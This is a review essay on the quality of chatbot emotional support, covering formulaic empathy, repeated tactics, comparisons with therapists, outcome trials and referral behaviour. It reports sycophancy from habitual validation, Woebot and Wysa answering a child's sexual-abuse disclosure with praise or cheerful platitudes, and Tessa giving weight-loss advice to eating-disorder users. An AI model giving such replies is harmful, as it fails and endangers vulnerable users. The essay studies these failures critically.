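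The comparison with Reddit commenters somewhat exaggerates the difference. The template has no letter for self-disclosure, so a comment that began with a personal experience could not match it, and 68% of the commenters described one. A chatbot cannot honestly copy that kind of variety. But only 17% of the replies by people with psychology degrees contained self-disclosure, and 60% of their replies departed from the template, so personal stories explain only part of the gap. The models are also all old by now, and they answered a single post under one short prompt. A different prompt or a longer conversation might have produced other patterns.

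Gueorguieva and colleagues describe the template without calling it a fault or recommending it. Paraphrasing and validating before giving advice is close to what counsellors learn. But the researchers warn that a model that responds the same way to every situation must be ignoring some features of each one, and that habitual validation may help explain sycophancy.

### Why people like these replies

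When 500 people rated the replies from the first study without knowing who had written them, the models scored between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy on a five-point scale, and the human writers scored 3.71. Length does not explain the difference, because the human replies were on average at least as long.

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how people perceive empathy from AI and from humans, found similar results. It pooled 19 effect sizes, all favouring AI, and estimated a Hedges' g of 0.54. Hedges' g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples, and a value of 0.54 means the average AI reply would be rated more empathic than roughly 71% of human replies.

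*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft et al., 2025) found a larger advantage in health care. Thirteen of its 15 studies reported significantly higher empathy ratings for chatbots, and the pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations. But the studies compared only text, which leaves out a doctor's voice and manner, and they relied on raters standing in for the patients.

One explanation is that a model produces a kind of average of human support. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton compares this to a livestock fair where hundreds of people guessed the weight of a cow. Their average was more accurate than most of the individual guesses because the errors cancelled out. Similarly, a model trained on many messages of comfort may leave out the clumsy and self-absorbed parts. If Thornton is right,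 averaging could also explain why the replies are so alike, since it removes what is distinctive about each person's way of helping.

People rate AI-written replies as more empathic and supportive when they believe a human wrote them. Rubin, Li and colleagues found this in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, which reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. A likely reason for the difference is that people value empathy partly for the time and effort it takes, and a chatbot puts in neither.

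Chatbot users usually know that they are talking to a machine, which reduces the benefit they get from the wording of its replies. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the effects of wording and label cancelled out, so that people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the labels were accurate. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports that participants who could choose between the two sources preferred human replies, but rated AI replies higher when they chose them. Since participants rated only replies from the source they had chosen, some of that advantage may reflect a favourable attitude to AI at the moment of choosing.

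Rating single replies is also a poor way to detect a formula. Each rater in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study read four to eight replies, some written by people and some by AI. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening reads far more than that, all from one source. The researchers expect the pattern to become noticeable after several interactions.

### Repetition from one reply to the next

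To find out whether models adapt during a conversation, Zhan and colleagues measured how often a tactic in one reply appears again in the next. They call this rate "stickiness" and define it as

P(T in reply t | T in reply t − 1)

where T is a tactic. To calculate it for a whole conversation, count the tactics in every reply except the last, and find the share that recur in the reply that follows. Here is an invented conversation with the user whose manager criticised them:

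| What the user has just said | Tactics in the chatbot's reply | Tactics repeated from the previous reply |
|---|---|---|
| The manager criticised them in public | Paraphrasing, validation, advice | – |
| The report did contain wrong figures | Validation, advice, information | 2 of 3 |
| The corrected report is due at noon | Paraphrasing, validation, advice | 2 of 3 |
| They are afraid of crying in the meeting | Validation, questioning | 1 of 3 |

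Five of the nine tactics recur, a rate of 0.56. In Zhan and colleagues' study, GPT-4 had the same rate, GPT-3.5 had 0.52 and Llama 2 had 0.50. Supporters in 50 conversations between people had a rate of 0.27. A standard measure of similarity in meaning gave almost identical scores for models and people, so a developer relying on it would have missed the repetition.

Some of the gap comes from reply length, since the human supporters' replies averaged only 21 words and two tactics. A supporter who picks two of the ten tactics at random will repeat 20% of them by chance, but one who picks five will repeat half. Zhan and colleagues partly addressed this by checking whether a tactic was more likely to appear when the previous reply had also used it. The previous reply made little difference for human supporters but a large one for models, so models do seem more prone to repeating tactics, though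 probably less so than the headline rates suggest.

It is unclear how much repetitive support bothers users. In 69 rated conversations, users who received more repetitive support were less willing to use the chatbot again (a correlation of −0.29, p = 0.017). The correlations with three other measures of satisfaction were weaker and not significant, and the one significant result would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four measures. Users may also cause the repetition themselves by restating a problem.

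### Training a model to vary its tactics

Zhan and colleagues developed a training method called MINT (Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training) to reduce repetition. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For each point in a conversation, the model writes eight candidate replies. A separate model, trained on more than 36,000 comparisons between counselling replies, scores their quality. Another program labels the tactics in each sentence, and the candidate earns a novelty reward for differing from the previous reply:

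D = Σ q log(q / p)

Here q is a tactic's share of the candidate and p is its share of the previous reply. The sum runs over all ten tactics, and a small constant added to each count prevents division by zero. If the previous reply consisted of two validating sentences, a candidate that also consists of two validating sentences gets a D of 0, and one that consists of two questions gets about 2.0.

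The researchers also tried a reward for breadth, meaning the use of many tactics within one reply. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, the larger of the two small models they trained:

| Method | Empathy score (1–5) | Repetition rate | Tactics per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 3.75 | 0.57 | 4.65 |
| Prompt listing tactics already used | 3.78 | 0.40 | 4.54 |
| Training for quality | 4.62 | 0.67 | 6.58 |
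| Training for quality and novelty | 4.67 | 0.42 | 4.67 |
| Training for quality and breadth | 3.49 | 0.86 | 8.83 |

Nearly all the gain in empathy came from the quality reward, which also made the model more repetitive. Adding the novelty reward removed that side effect. The breadth reward made replies worse, because the model used almost nine tactics in each one and repeatedly turned the conversation towards itself.

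A prompt that listed previously used tactics reduced repetition about as much as MINT did, but it did not make the replies noticeably more empathic. Developers who cannot retrain a model could start with such a prompt. On the smaller model, MINT improved empathy but left repetition at 0.51, the same as with an ordinary prompt.

The most useful change may have been in the content of the replies. On a five-point scale, Qwen3-4B's score for unsolicited advice fell from 2.01 to 1.11 with MINT, and its score for encouraging the person to say more rose from 1.64 to 4.86. An LLM judge gave these scores, and it agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But the researchers inserted each reply into an existing conversation between two people, so the model never had to follow up its own earlier replies and nobody answered what it wrote.

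### When a person needs the same thing twice

Variety is only a rough measure of responsiveness. A woman whose father has just died may want the same gentle support in the tenth message as in the first. Someone who avoids a question about their safety needs to be asked again. MINT's quality reward should penalise a change of tactic that is clearly wrong, but when two replies are equally good, the novelty reward favours the one that changes tactic, even if the person has asked for more of the same.

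A conversation between two people in Zhan and colleagues' test set shows that replies can repeat a tactic while the conversation still develops. One person had felt detached from everything since a promotion, and the other asked a question in each of the first five replies. By the researchers' labels, four of the seven tactics that could have recurred did so, a rate of 0.57, which is about as high as GPT-4's. Yet each question was about something new, and the first person went on to talk about guilt towards their family and fear of seeming ungrateful to their boss.

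Clarifying questions can also become formulaic. Chin, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots’ Empathetic Conversations and Responses*, sent messages about low mood to eight commercial systems and found that Woebot answered with a clarifying question 97.3% of the time. Replika expressed empathy in 28 of 36 replies, and ChatGPT gave mainly general information in 40 of 42. Each product tended to give one type of reply, which could suit some messages but not others.

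Developers would do better to measure whether a reply responds to what has changed since the last one. Repeating a tactic is a problem mainly when the user has given an important new fact, asked for something different, or said that the previous reply did not help. In the invented conversation above, a third reply offering breathing exercises would fail a user whose report was due at noon, while one advising the user to correct the figures first would be good, although both would produce the same string of letters.

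### Stock replies to serious disclosures

A generic reply wastes a little time when someone has had a bad day at work, but it can leave a child in danger after a disclosure of abuse. Some years before ChatGPT's release, the BBC tested the scripted apps Woebot and Wysa, both then rated suitable for children. The BBC's *Child advice chatbots fail to spot sexual abuse* reports that a tester posed as a 12-year-old being forced to have sex. Woebot replied that it was sorry, then added that the message showed "how much you care about connection and that's really kind of beautiful".

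The sentence praised a child for a quality unrelated to the crime and gave them no way to get help, though it might have suited someone upset about a quarrel with a friend. When the tester added that they were scared, Woebot suggested rewriting the negative thought to make it more balanced, a standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy, even though the fear was justified.

Wysa responded to the same disclosure by saying that the user seemed to be doing well overall. It also suggested contacting a psychologist, then displayed a cartoon whale with the words "keep swimming". In another test, the tester described making themselves vomit, and Wysa asked what they were looking forward to that day. When the tester typed "throwing up", Wysa answered, "It's always nice to learn more about you and what makes you happy."

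Both apps did direct users to emergency services when messages suggested self-harm, but their makers had overlooked other dangers. Woebot's makers updated the app to recognise the BBC's phrases and introduced an age check for over-18s. Wysa's makers promised an update. Adding phrases helps only with disclosures that resemble them. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) cites a broader explanation for such failures: chatbots could not put users' cues in context or remember earlier conversations.

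Current language models are much better at recognising an explicit disclosure than an implicit danger. korabench's *We evaluated the AI apps kids use* found that most of the eleven apps tested handled explicit subjects such as sexual abuse acceptably, although eight had no real way to reach an authority that could act. The apps did worse when the danger was implicit, and seven coached a child on how to get closer to a man in his twenties.

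Chatbots can also give general advice when a user needs a specific response. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that chatbots often kept giving general advice when teenagers urgently needed professional help. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, according to Axios' *Chatbots unsafe for teen mental health support* (2025). When a reply is fluent and mentions the user's own details, this failure is harder to notice than Woebot's compliment was.

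In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Moylan and Doherty (2025) asked eight mental health professionals to play the part of their own clients while talking to Wysa and Replika. The professionals called Wysa's replies "generic" and "scripted". A social worker who disclosed abuse was offered a grounding exercise, a way to calm down by attending to one's surroundings. A trainee psychotherapist said twice that she was struggling and got the same words back both times. The professionals took this repetition as a sign that the chatbot had not understood, although repeating a client's words is a recognised way to show understanding.

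The study was small, its participants averaged less than two years of professional experience, and the conversations took place in 2023. Still, users in Woebot's early trial had the same complaint, finding the chatbot empathetic but repetitive.

### Checks for a reviewer

The simplest check for formulaic empathy is to paste the reply under a different message and see whether it fits equally well. "I'm so sorry you're going through this. Your feelings are valid. Be gentle with yourself and talk to someone you trust" would fit a message about a failed exam, a bereavement or an assault. One general sentence is fine, since "I'm so sorry" is often the right way to begin. A reply is formulaic when nothing in it depends on what the person wrote.

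Paraphrasing can make a generic reply look specific, so the reviewer should also cross out every phrase that only restates the user's message. The details have not shaped the advice if a reply to the user with the critical manager mentions the meeting, the manager and the lost sleep, but the remaining text recommends deep breathing and a journal.

Next, the reviewer can underline the most serious or urgent fact in the user's message and look for the part of the reply that deals with it. In the video game example, that fact was the self-harm, but the reply's first advice was about time limits.

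A reviewer can test a question in the reply by imagining two different answers and asking whether the chatbot's next message should differ. "Have you eaten today?" passes this test when the user has mentioned skipping meals, but "How does that make you feel?" often fails when the user has just explained how they feel.

Other signs appear only across several replies. A reviewer can list, in order, the tactics a chatbot uses in its first replies to ten very different messages, such as a bereavement, an unpaid bill and a panic attack. If the lists are nearly identical, the chatbot is probably following a formula. Within a conversation, the reviewer can check how the chatbot responds when the user writes something like "I've tried that" or "that's not what I meant". If it validates the frustration and then rewords the same advice, it has not taken the correction into account.

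## Giving practical advice that fits the person

A chatbot that validates a user's frustration and then rewords the same advice can draw complaints both that it only sympathises and that it never stops giving tips. Researchers have found both faults, sometimes in the same replies. Studies that compare chatbots with therapists suggest that both occur because chatbots ask too few questions.

### Therapists and chatbots with the same clients

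Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, gave two fictional cases to 17 licensed therapists and seven chatbots. In the first case, a man was caught between his girlfriend and his family. In the second, a person described depression and social anxiety, and later suicidal thoughts. Each case was a series of five or six client messages written in advance, so the replies could not change what the client said next. The chatbots were the May 2024 versions of three general assistants (including ChatGPT), two companion apps and two services for talking to invented characters.

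Two raters labelled what each reply did. These are the averages per therapist or chatbot:

| What the replies did | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for specific detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Taught something about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmed something positive about the client | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassured the client | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Total words | 393 | 1,415 |

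The chatbots gave more comfort and more advice than the therapists. The clearest difference was in the balance between asking and advising. Therapists asked for detail 2.2 times for every suggestion they made, while chatbots made 2.2 suggestions for every request for detail.

The chatbots also wrote 3.6 times as many words. Length alone could explain their extra suggestions and affirmation, but not why they asked for detail about half as often. The differences in asking and suggesting would still be significant after a standard correction for testing eight behaviours, but those in teaching, affirmation and reassurance would not.

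The therapists then commented on transcripts from ChatGPT, Pi and Replika. They liked the validation, and one thought ChatGPT's opening sounded much like a therapist's. But they found the advice generic and premature. One pointed out that nobody had established whether the man had met his girlfriend last week or three years ago. Another objected to Replika's advice on reasoning with the family, because in some traditional families nobody argues with the father. A client from such a family might conclude that the chatbot did not understand, and then stop talking.

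Some of the criticism reflects the norms of therapy. Most of the therapists saw their work as "inquiry rather than advice", and one said a good counsellor should not hand out action items. But someone who asks a chatbot how to tell their boss about a panic attack may want action items. Yoo, Rodriguez and Shi (2025), in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, interviewed 17 people with experience of depression who had tried a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The participants valued information as well as emotional support, and wanted both tailored to them. The poor fit of a chatbot's suggestions is therefore a stronger objection than their number, and would be a fault in any helper.

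### An earlier comparison with good and poor counselling

In *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (2024), Chiu, Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2. Their method, BOLT, labels each message from a therapist or model by technique, using 13 categories such as reflecting a feeling or solving a problem. It then compares how often the models use each technique with how often therapists used it in 259 human motivational interviewing conversations, which experts had classed as high or low quality.

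Therapists in the good conversations asked more about the client's experiences and did less problem-solving than those in the poor ones. GPT-4's rate of problem-solving was 31.9 percentage points above the average for human therapists and 27.3 points above the rate in the poor conversations. Its rate of asking about experiences was 14.2 points below the therapists' average. When clients shared negative emotions, GPT-4's rate of offering solutions was 18.1 points higher than the therapists'. But all four models reflected clients' emotions slightly more often than the average therapist, as good therapists do.

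Chiu and colleagues suspect training is responsible. Developers commonly train models on people's judgements of individual replies, which favours replies that look helpful immediately. A question may help the user more, but its benefit appears only after the user answers it.

A different system prompt changed this behaviour in some models. When instructed to ask more about experiences, GPT-4 did so in 57.0% of its replies, up from 29.9%. When instructed to do less problem-solving, it problem-solved in 26.5% of its replies, down from 47.6%. GPT-3.5 asked more when told to but barely reduced its problem-solving (40.1% to 39.2%). The Llama models reduced their problem-solving but did not ask more.

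The exact figures are uncertain because the program that labelled therapists' techniques was often wrong. It scored 57.7% on a measure of accuracy that gives rare and common techniques equal weight, compared with 14.1% for random guessing. BOLT also doesn't measure how skilfully a model reflects a feeling, only whether it does.

### A study that favoured the models' guidance

*Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (Badawi, Laskar and colleagues, 2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion, that models give reliable "cognitive" support, meaning safe and well-structured information, but are less consistent emotionally. Nine models each replied once to each of 500 messages from counselling datasets. Two co-authors with psychiatric training scored all 4,500 replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

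The scores only partly support that conclusion. Safety averaged 4.89, interpretation 4.85, informativeness 4.11, helpfulness 4.06 and empathy 4.03. Guidance, the quality closest to practical advice, had the lowest average, at 3.80. Badawi and colleagues class guidance, informativeness and safety as cognitive, and the other three as emotional. With that grouping, the cognitive scores average 4.27 and the emotional ones 4.31, so the gap disappears. The gap described in the paper's conclusion comes from counting interpretation as a cognitive strength.

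The models also had different strengths. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher for guidance than for empathy (4.37 against 3.99), and GPT-4o did about equally well on both (4.43 and 4.38). A small Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained scored 3.67 for guidance and 4.24 for empathy. The study therefore does not establish that language models are generally better at guidance than at empathy.

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) showed 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists answers to questions from an online counselling forum. Some answers had been written for the forum by therapists, and others came from chatbots. Without being told which were which, both groups rated the chatbots' answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive. Even so, 74% of participants said they would rather go to a human therapist if they needed support.

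### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | What the model received | Comparison | Credit for asking questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholich and colleagues | A client's messages, one at a time | Therapists answering the same messages | Yes |
| Chiu and colleagues | An instruction to act as a therapist, and a conversation | Good and poor counselling sessions | Yes |
| Badawi and colleagues | An instruction to act as a psychiatrist and "offer clear guidance", and one message | Other models | No |
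| Wang and colleagues | One forum question | Therapists' forum answers | No |

The two studies that counted questions found that chatbots asked too few, while the two with more favourable results did not score whether responses asked questions. Wang and colleagues had participants rate whether a response "answers the question", so a therapist who replied by asking for more information would probably have lost points. A single reply to a forum question also has to be useful without further conversation. In those conditions, a long, well-organised answer is sensible.

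Prompts and comparison groups also affect what the results show. Badawi and colleagues told the models to offer guidance and then scored them on it. The study included no therapists, so a score of 4 out of 5 shows that the evaluators approved of a reply, but not that a therapist would have done worse. Chiu and colleagues judged models by the standards of motivational interviewing, which discourages early advice more than some other methods do. Dolan reports in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (2026) that beliefs about who wrote the words also affect ratings of therapy transcripts. All the models in these four studies are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products.

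Failure to ask questions can explain much of why chatbot replies seem merely validating or too generic. A chatbot that has asked nothing knows only what the user has volunteered, so it can repeat that back sympathetically or add general information. Many replies do both. The advice is then useless to users who wanted help and comes too soon for those who wanted to talk.

But asking more questions would not fix every case. Even when a chatbot has the facts, it may endorse a user's unfair accusation because its training rewards agreement. It may also ask a good question and ignore the answer.

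### Following a method without adapting it

Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, tested whether a chatbot could use what it learned over a whole session. They gave 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress one session of cognitive behavioural therapy with a chatbot. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that the participants were university students with problems such as perfectionism or anxiety about presentations. They exchanged an average of 49 messages with the chatbot in 30 minutes, so it had plenty of opportunity to ask questions.

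A second model tracked the conversation and the time, and prompted the chatbot to move from getting acquainted to working out the problem, then to a technique for change, and finally to the close. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, a standard measure of therapists' skill with a maximum of 66 points. The chatbot scored at least 40, the threshold for competence, in 30 of the 65 sessions.

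The chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills such as warmth and collaboration, but it was weaker at skills specific to the treatment, such as identifying a person's key beliefs, guiding them to their own discoveries and adapting a technique to suit them. A student who dreads presentations because she once froze in front of a class may need a different exercise from one who thinks that anything short of brilliance is failure. If a chatbot leads both through the same session, it may not help either of them much, even if the session is well run.

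The comparison with human therapists used 18 earlier studies. The chatbot scored lower overall (d = −0.30), but it did not differ significantly from the therapists in the six best-conducted studies (d = −0.08). The therapists in those studies had treated different people, often with more serious problems. The students scoring the chatbot knew it was an AI, and they worked from text, although the scale was designed for recordings.

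*Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports a clearer result from a direct comparison, in which a psychiatrist experienced in cognitive behavioural therapy consistently scored better than a chatbot at delivering it by text. The study compared only one psychiatrist with one chatbot, so its result can't be generalised to all psychiatrists or chatbots.

### Whether people get better

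Skill is worth measuring because it should help people recover, but it does not guarantee recovery, which some trials have measured directly. The best known of these trials tested Therabot, a generative chatbot built at Dartmouth College for mental health treatment. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) calls Therabot the first generative mental health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial. The participants in the trial, published in 2025, were adults with significant depression or anxiety, or at raised risk of an eating disorder. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) reports that users' symptoms fell more than those of people on a waiting list.

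Depression symptoms among Therabot users fell by 39% over four weeks, as Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) note in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*. Some of that fall would probably have happened without treatment, so the trial compared users with people on a waiting list. Those people received no sympathy, advice or regular conversation, and they had no reason to expect improvement yet. The trial is therefore evidence that Therabot as a whole helped, but it cannot show how much of the benefit came from validation or from practical exercises.

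Menzel and colleagues tested a single conversation of about 20 minutes with overit, a chatbot designed to change how people think about a breakup. They randomly assigned 254 adults in the US and UK to the chatbot or to surveys alone. The chatbot first asked what had happened and how the person felt. It then looked for a painful conclusion, such as "I was abandoned because I am not enough", and explored the evidence for and against it. Finally, it asked "what if" questions to suggest other explanations, then helped the person put any new understanding into words.

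Menzel and colleagues argue that a model told in one prompt both to validate people and to challenge their beliefs tends to validate. They therefore gave their chatbot instructions for only one stage at a time and used a separate call to the model to check its progress. The chatbot could not suggest other explanations until that check had found a specific belief to work on.

Seven days later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points among people who had used the chatbot and by 3.7 points in the comparison group, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. After about a month, it had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. The comparison group was catching up, so the chatbot may have sped up recovery without changing how far people eventually recovered.

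This fits Nils and Rimé's finding that reframing reduces distress, but it does not isolate reframing as the cause, because the comparison group had no conversation and only chatbot users saw a personal "recovery score". A third of participants also dropped out before the seven-day survey. The average breakup had happened almost 18 months earlier, so the result may not apply to people whose breakup is recent. Menzel and colleagues propose a better test, in which the comparison group would talk to a chatbot that offers empathy without challenging beliefs.

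Only one trial here varied emotional tone while keeping the practical task the same, and it was about computer problems. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 30 friends and relatives to imagine a fault, such as Word crashing, and a mood. Fourteen used a version of GPT-3.5 that responded to their emotions, and 16 used one that stayed unemotional and kept to the problem.

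People trusted the emotionally sensitive version more (4.14 against 3.13 out of 5) and rated it as more knowledgeable (4.36 against 3.44). But it did not solve significantly more problems, and negative feelings fell by similar amounts with both versions. Overall, two-thirds of participants said their problem had been solved.

This experiment comes closest to separating validation from practical help, although responding to emotion is broader than validating it. It was a small class project on invented problems, and with groups of 14 and 16 people it could easily have missed a real difference in results. It also had no version that offered sympathy without technical help. Still, the higher ratings for knowledge are concerning, because if warmth makes a chatbot seem more competent without making it so, users may be more willing to follow advice that does not suit them.

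None of these trials provides much evidence on whether benefits last. Im and Woo (2025) reviewed studies of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy and found that the studies used varied designs and outcomes and had limited long-term evidence.

### Ordinary advice that harmed particular users

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa after complaints that it had given weight-loss advice. Tessa had suggested that users eat fewer calories than their bodies use and weigh themselves regularly. Many leaflets for people who want to lose weight give similar tips, but Tessa gave them to visitors to an eating disorder charity.

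For someone with anorexia, counting calories may be part of the illness. Chiu and colleagues explain that a person with an eating disorder could take a model's weight-loss advice as support for harmful behaviour, while the same advice might not harm someone else in this way. A reviewer who checked Tessa's sentences only for medical accuracy, without considering who would read them, could have passed them all.

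The charity knew why people visited its website, so it could have ruled out weight-loss advice for everyone. A general-purpose chatbot has a harder task because most people who ask about losing weight do not have an eating disorder. It should check what the user has already written for signs of one, such as skipped meals, vomiting or fear of gaining a little weight. If it finds any, it should ask about the user's eating before it offers a diet.

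Other common tips can be wrong for some people. Vigorous exercise is risky for someone with an untreated heart condition, and "talk to your partner about how you feel" may be dangerous advice if the partner is violent. Disclaimers at the end of a list do little to prevent harm, because the user may not know the exception applies to them.

### From a generic list to a fitted suggestion

Suppose a man writes, "I've been off work with depression for a month and I hardly leave the flat. I know I should get out more." He has a doctor, and the chatbot has already checked that he is not in danger. A generic reply would call his situation understandable, then recommend a morning walk, the gym, coffee with a friend, volunteering and a regular routine. Each suggestion is reasonable, but he hasn't said which of them he could manage.

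A better reply starts with his goal: "It's hard to get going again after a month like that. What would you most like to be able to do?" He answers that he wants to collect his daughter from school, which his sister has been doing for him. "Get out more" has become a trip to a known place at a known time. The trip also matters to him, whereas he had only thought he ought to get out more.

The chatbot then asks what he has already tried. He walked every morning for three days but gave up because his tablets leave him groggy until noon. This rules out the first item on the generic list and reveals a problem he could raise with his doctor or pharmacist, who may be able to suggest a different time for the dose. The chatbot should not suggest that he change the time on his own.

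Next the chatbot asks what makes the school run difficult, since money, health, childcare, other people's reactions and many other limits can make advice fail. The man says that parents at the gate ask why he isn't at work. If the chatbot had guessed that he was only tired, its advice might have led him into the conversation he dreads.

Three questions are enough here, and the chatbot should ask them one at a time. Some of Menzel and colleagues' participants wanted shorter replies with fewer questions in each. The chatbot should skip anything the user has already explained. If he wants an idea immediately, it can offer one and state its assumption: "If afternoons are easier for you, you could start with a short walk after lunch." He can correct the assumption without first answering a series of questions.

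Once he has agreed to hear ideas, the chatbot should offer one or two: "You could walk to the school and back at two tomorrow, before the other parents arrive. Or you could go with your sister at pick-up time and let her do the talking. Would either of those work?" Both suggestions lead towards his goal, avoid the mornings and take account of the other parents. Offering two also gives him some control without making him sort through a long list while he is depressed.

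The chatbot also needs to know what he thinks of the suggestions. One therapist in Scholich and colleagues' study described laying out options and asking clients what they thought of them, which the chatbots had not done. If the man answers "I suppose I could do the two o'clock one", the chatbot should ask what might get in the way. He may say he won't go if it rains, and they can then agree that on a wet day he will walk to the corner shop instead. If he rejects both ideas, the chatbot should find out why before it suggests a third.

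Finally, the chatbot can invite him to say the next day how it went. This works only if the product keeps the conversation or he can return to it, and the chatbot should not promise to check on him if it cannot send the first message. If he says he turned back halfway, "Well done for trying" would be kind, but the chatbot also needs to ask what happened at that point. If he saw a parent he knew, he could take another street. If he was exhausted after five minutes, he needs a shorter walk and should tell his doctor.

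No trial has tested this sequence as a whole in a chatbot. The argument for it is based on how therapists work and on the faults they found in advice given without it.

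## Referring a user to human help

Unlike the man who wanted to collect his daughter from school, many people who tell a chatbot about low mood or lost sleep have nobody treating them. For them, the most useful practical help may be a referral to a clinician, a support line or someone they trust. Most are in no immediate danger, so the chatbot has time to find out whether they need a referral. Referring everybody would send someone to a therapist over one bad night, but waiting for signs of danger could mean that someone is depressed for months before the chatbot mentions a doctor.

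### A standard for helpers who are not clinicians

Mental Health First Aid, a training course that began in Australia, teaches members of the public to help someone with a mental health problem until professional help arrives or the crisis passes. *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that the course suits general-purpose chatbots better than the standards for therapists do, because it assumes no clinical expertise.

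The course's advice on depression comes from a Delphi study, in which experts rate proposals separately over several rounds and see the group's ratings in between. For *Offering mental health first aid to a person with depression*, Bond, Cottrill and colleagues (2019) collected proposals from 137 websites, 19 books and one journal article. One panel consisted almost entirely of people who had lived with depression, and the other of mental health professionals. A proposal entered the guidelines if at least 80% of each panel rated it essential or important, and the panels voted again on those that narrowly missed. They accepted 183 of the 352 proposals. Of the 86 people who began, 53 finished all three rounds.

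Because both panels had to agree, the guidelines leave out some advice that only the professionals liked. The professionals wanted first aiders to tell the person that depression is an illness, for example, but the people with lived experience preferred to discuss symptoms without a label.

The study shows what these experts agreed on, but it did not test whether the advice works. The participants all came from five wealthy English-speaking countries, and 45% were Mental Health First Aid instructors.

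According to Mental Health First Aid International's *MHFA Depression Guidelines* (2019), a first aider should encourage someone to see a professional once depression has lasted for weeks and interferes with everyday life. The first aider should get professional help immediately if the person has hallucinations or delusions, and may need to call an ambulance or a crisis team if there is a risk of harm. A first aider should therefore ask how long the person has felt this way, how it affects their days and whether they have spoken to anyone about it. For example, a student who has felt flat for three days since failing an exam may only need company, but one who has felt flat since September and stopped going to lectures should see a doctor.

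The guidelines also list responses that can make things worse. First aiders should not suggest a diagnosis, even tentatively, or overwhelm the person with information. They should not tell someone to cheer up, stay busy or get out more. They also should not push anyone into treatment, because pressure can put people off seeking help altogether. If the person refuses help, the first aider should ask why. The reason may be money, a doctor they dislike or a fear of being sent to hospital, and some of these worries can be eased. Unless somebody is at risk of harm, the person has the right to say no, and the first aider should leave the offer open.

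### How chatbots refer people

Benson and colleagues tested what makes chatbots refer a user to human help. They took 42 symptoms from two standard questionnaires, one for depression and one for anxiety. For each symptom, they wrote five messages at each of four levels of severity, from no symptom to severe, for a total of 840. For shakiness, the mildest message with a symptom described feeling jittery once that week and not worrying about it, while the most severe described feeling jittery all week with no control over it.

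Eight models answered every message. An LLM judge recorded whether each reply suggested a mental health professional, suggested another healthcare professional or gave contact details for a helpline. A team member trained in psychology also checked 336 of the replies. The judge's verdicts agreed well with the team member's (kappa 0.83 to 0.90), but the judge missed about a fifth of the helplines the team member found.

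To separate the effect of severity from that of the symptom, the researchers estimated how the odds of a referral changed from each severity level to the next. Odds are the probability of a referral divided by the probability of none. If a model referred users in 20% of replies to messages with no symptom and 80% of replies to messages with mild symptoms, the odds would rise from 0.25 to 4, a ratio of 16. If it then referred users in 90% of replies to messages with moderate symptoms, the odds would rise from 4 to 9, a ratio of 2.25.

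All eight models referred users far more often when a message contained a mild symptom than when it contained none. Referrals rose further with severity, but these increases were smaller and not always statistically significant. Suggestions to see a doctor or other healthcare professional rarely increased beyond the mild level. All the models made a referral even in response to "My energy levels have not changed much."

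The sharp rise in referrals at the first symptom may include a good deal of reasonable caution, even though it seems a poor match for guidelines based on duration and daily functioning. Someone who has been tossing and turning in bed does not obviously need a professional, but after such a mild complaint it is often sensible to suggest seeing a therapist if the symptoms get worse. The judge scored this conditional advice the same as telling someone to book an appointment now.

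The models referred people to mental health professionals and helplines more often for emotional symptoms, such as sadness, and to doctors more often for physical symptoms, such as dizziness. They made more referrals overall for physical symptoms. Suggesting a doctor for a pounding heart is reasonable, since it can have a physical cause, but it is harder to justify referring people less often for hopelessness than for sweating.

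Four models often gave helpline details, and the other four rarely did. Some of the replies that contained a referral were also long enough to hide it:

| Feature of the replies | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 358 | 145 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 808 (Gemma-3-12B) |
| How far into the reply a helpline appeared | 66.0% | 49.4% (GPT-5-Mini) | 86.3% (Gemma-3-12B) |
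| Annotated replies that suggested a diagnosis | 23.5% | 7.1% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 45.2% (Gemma-3-12B) |

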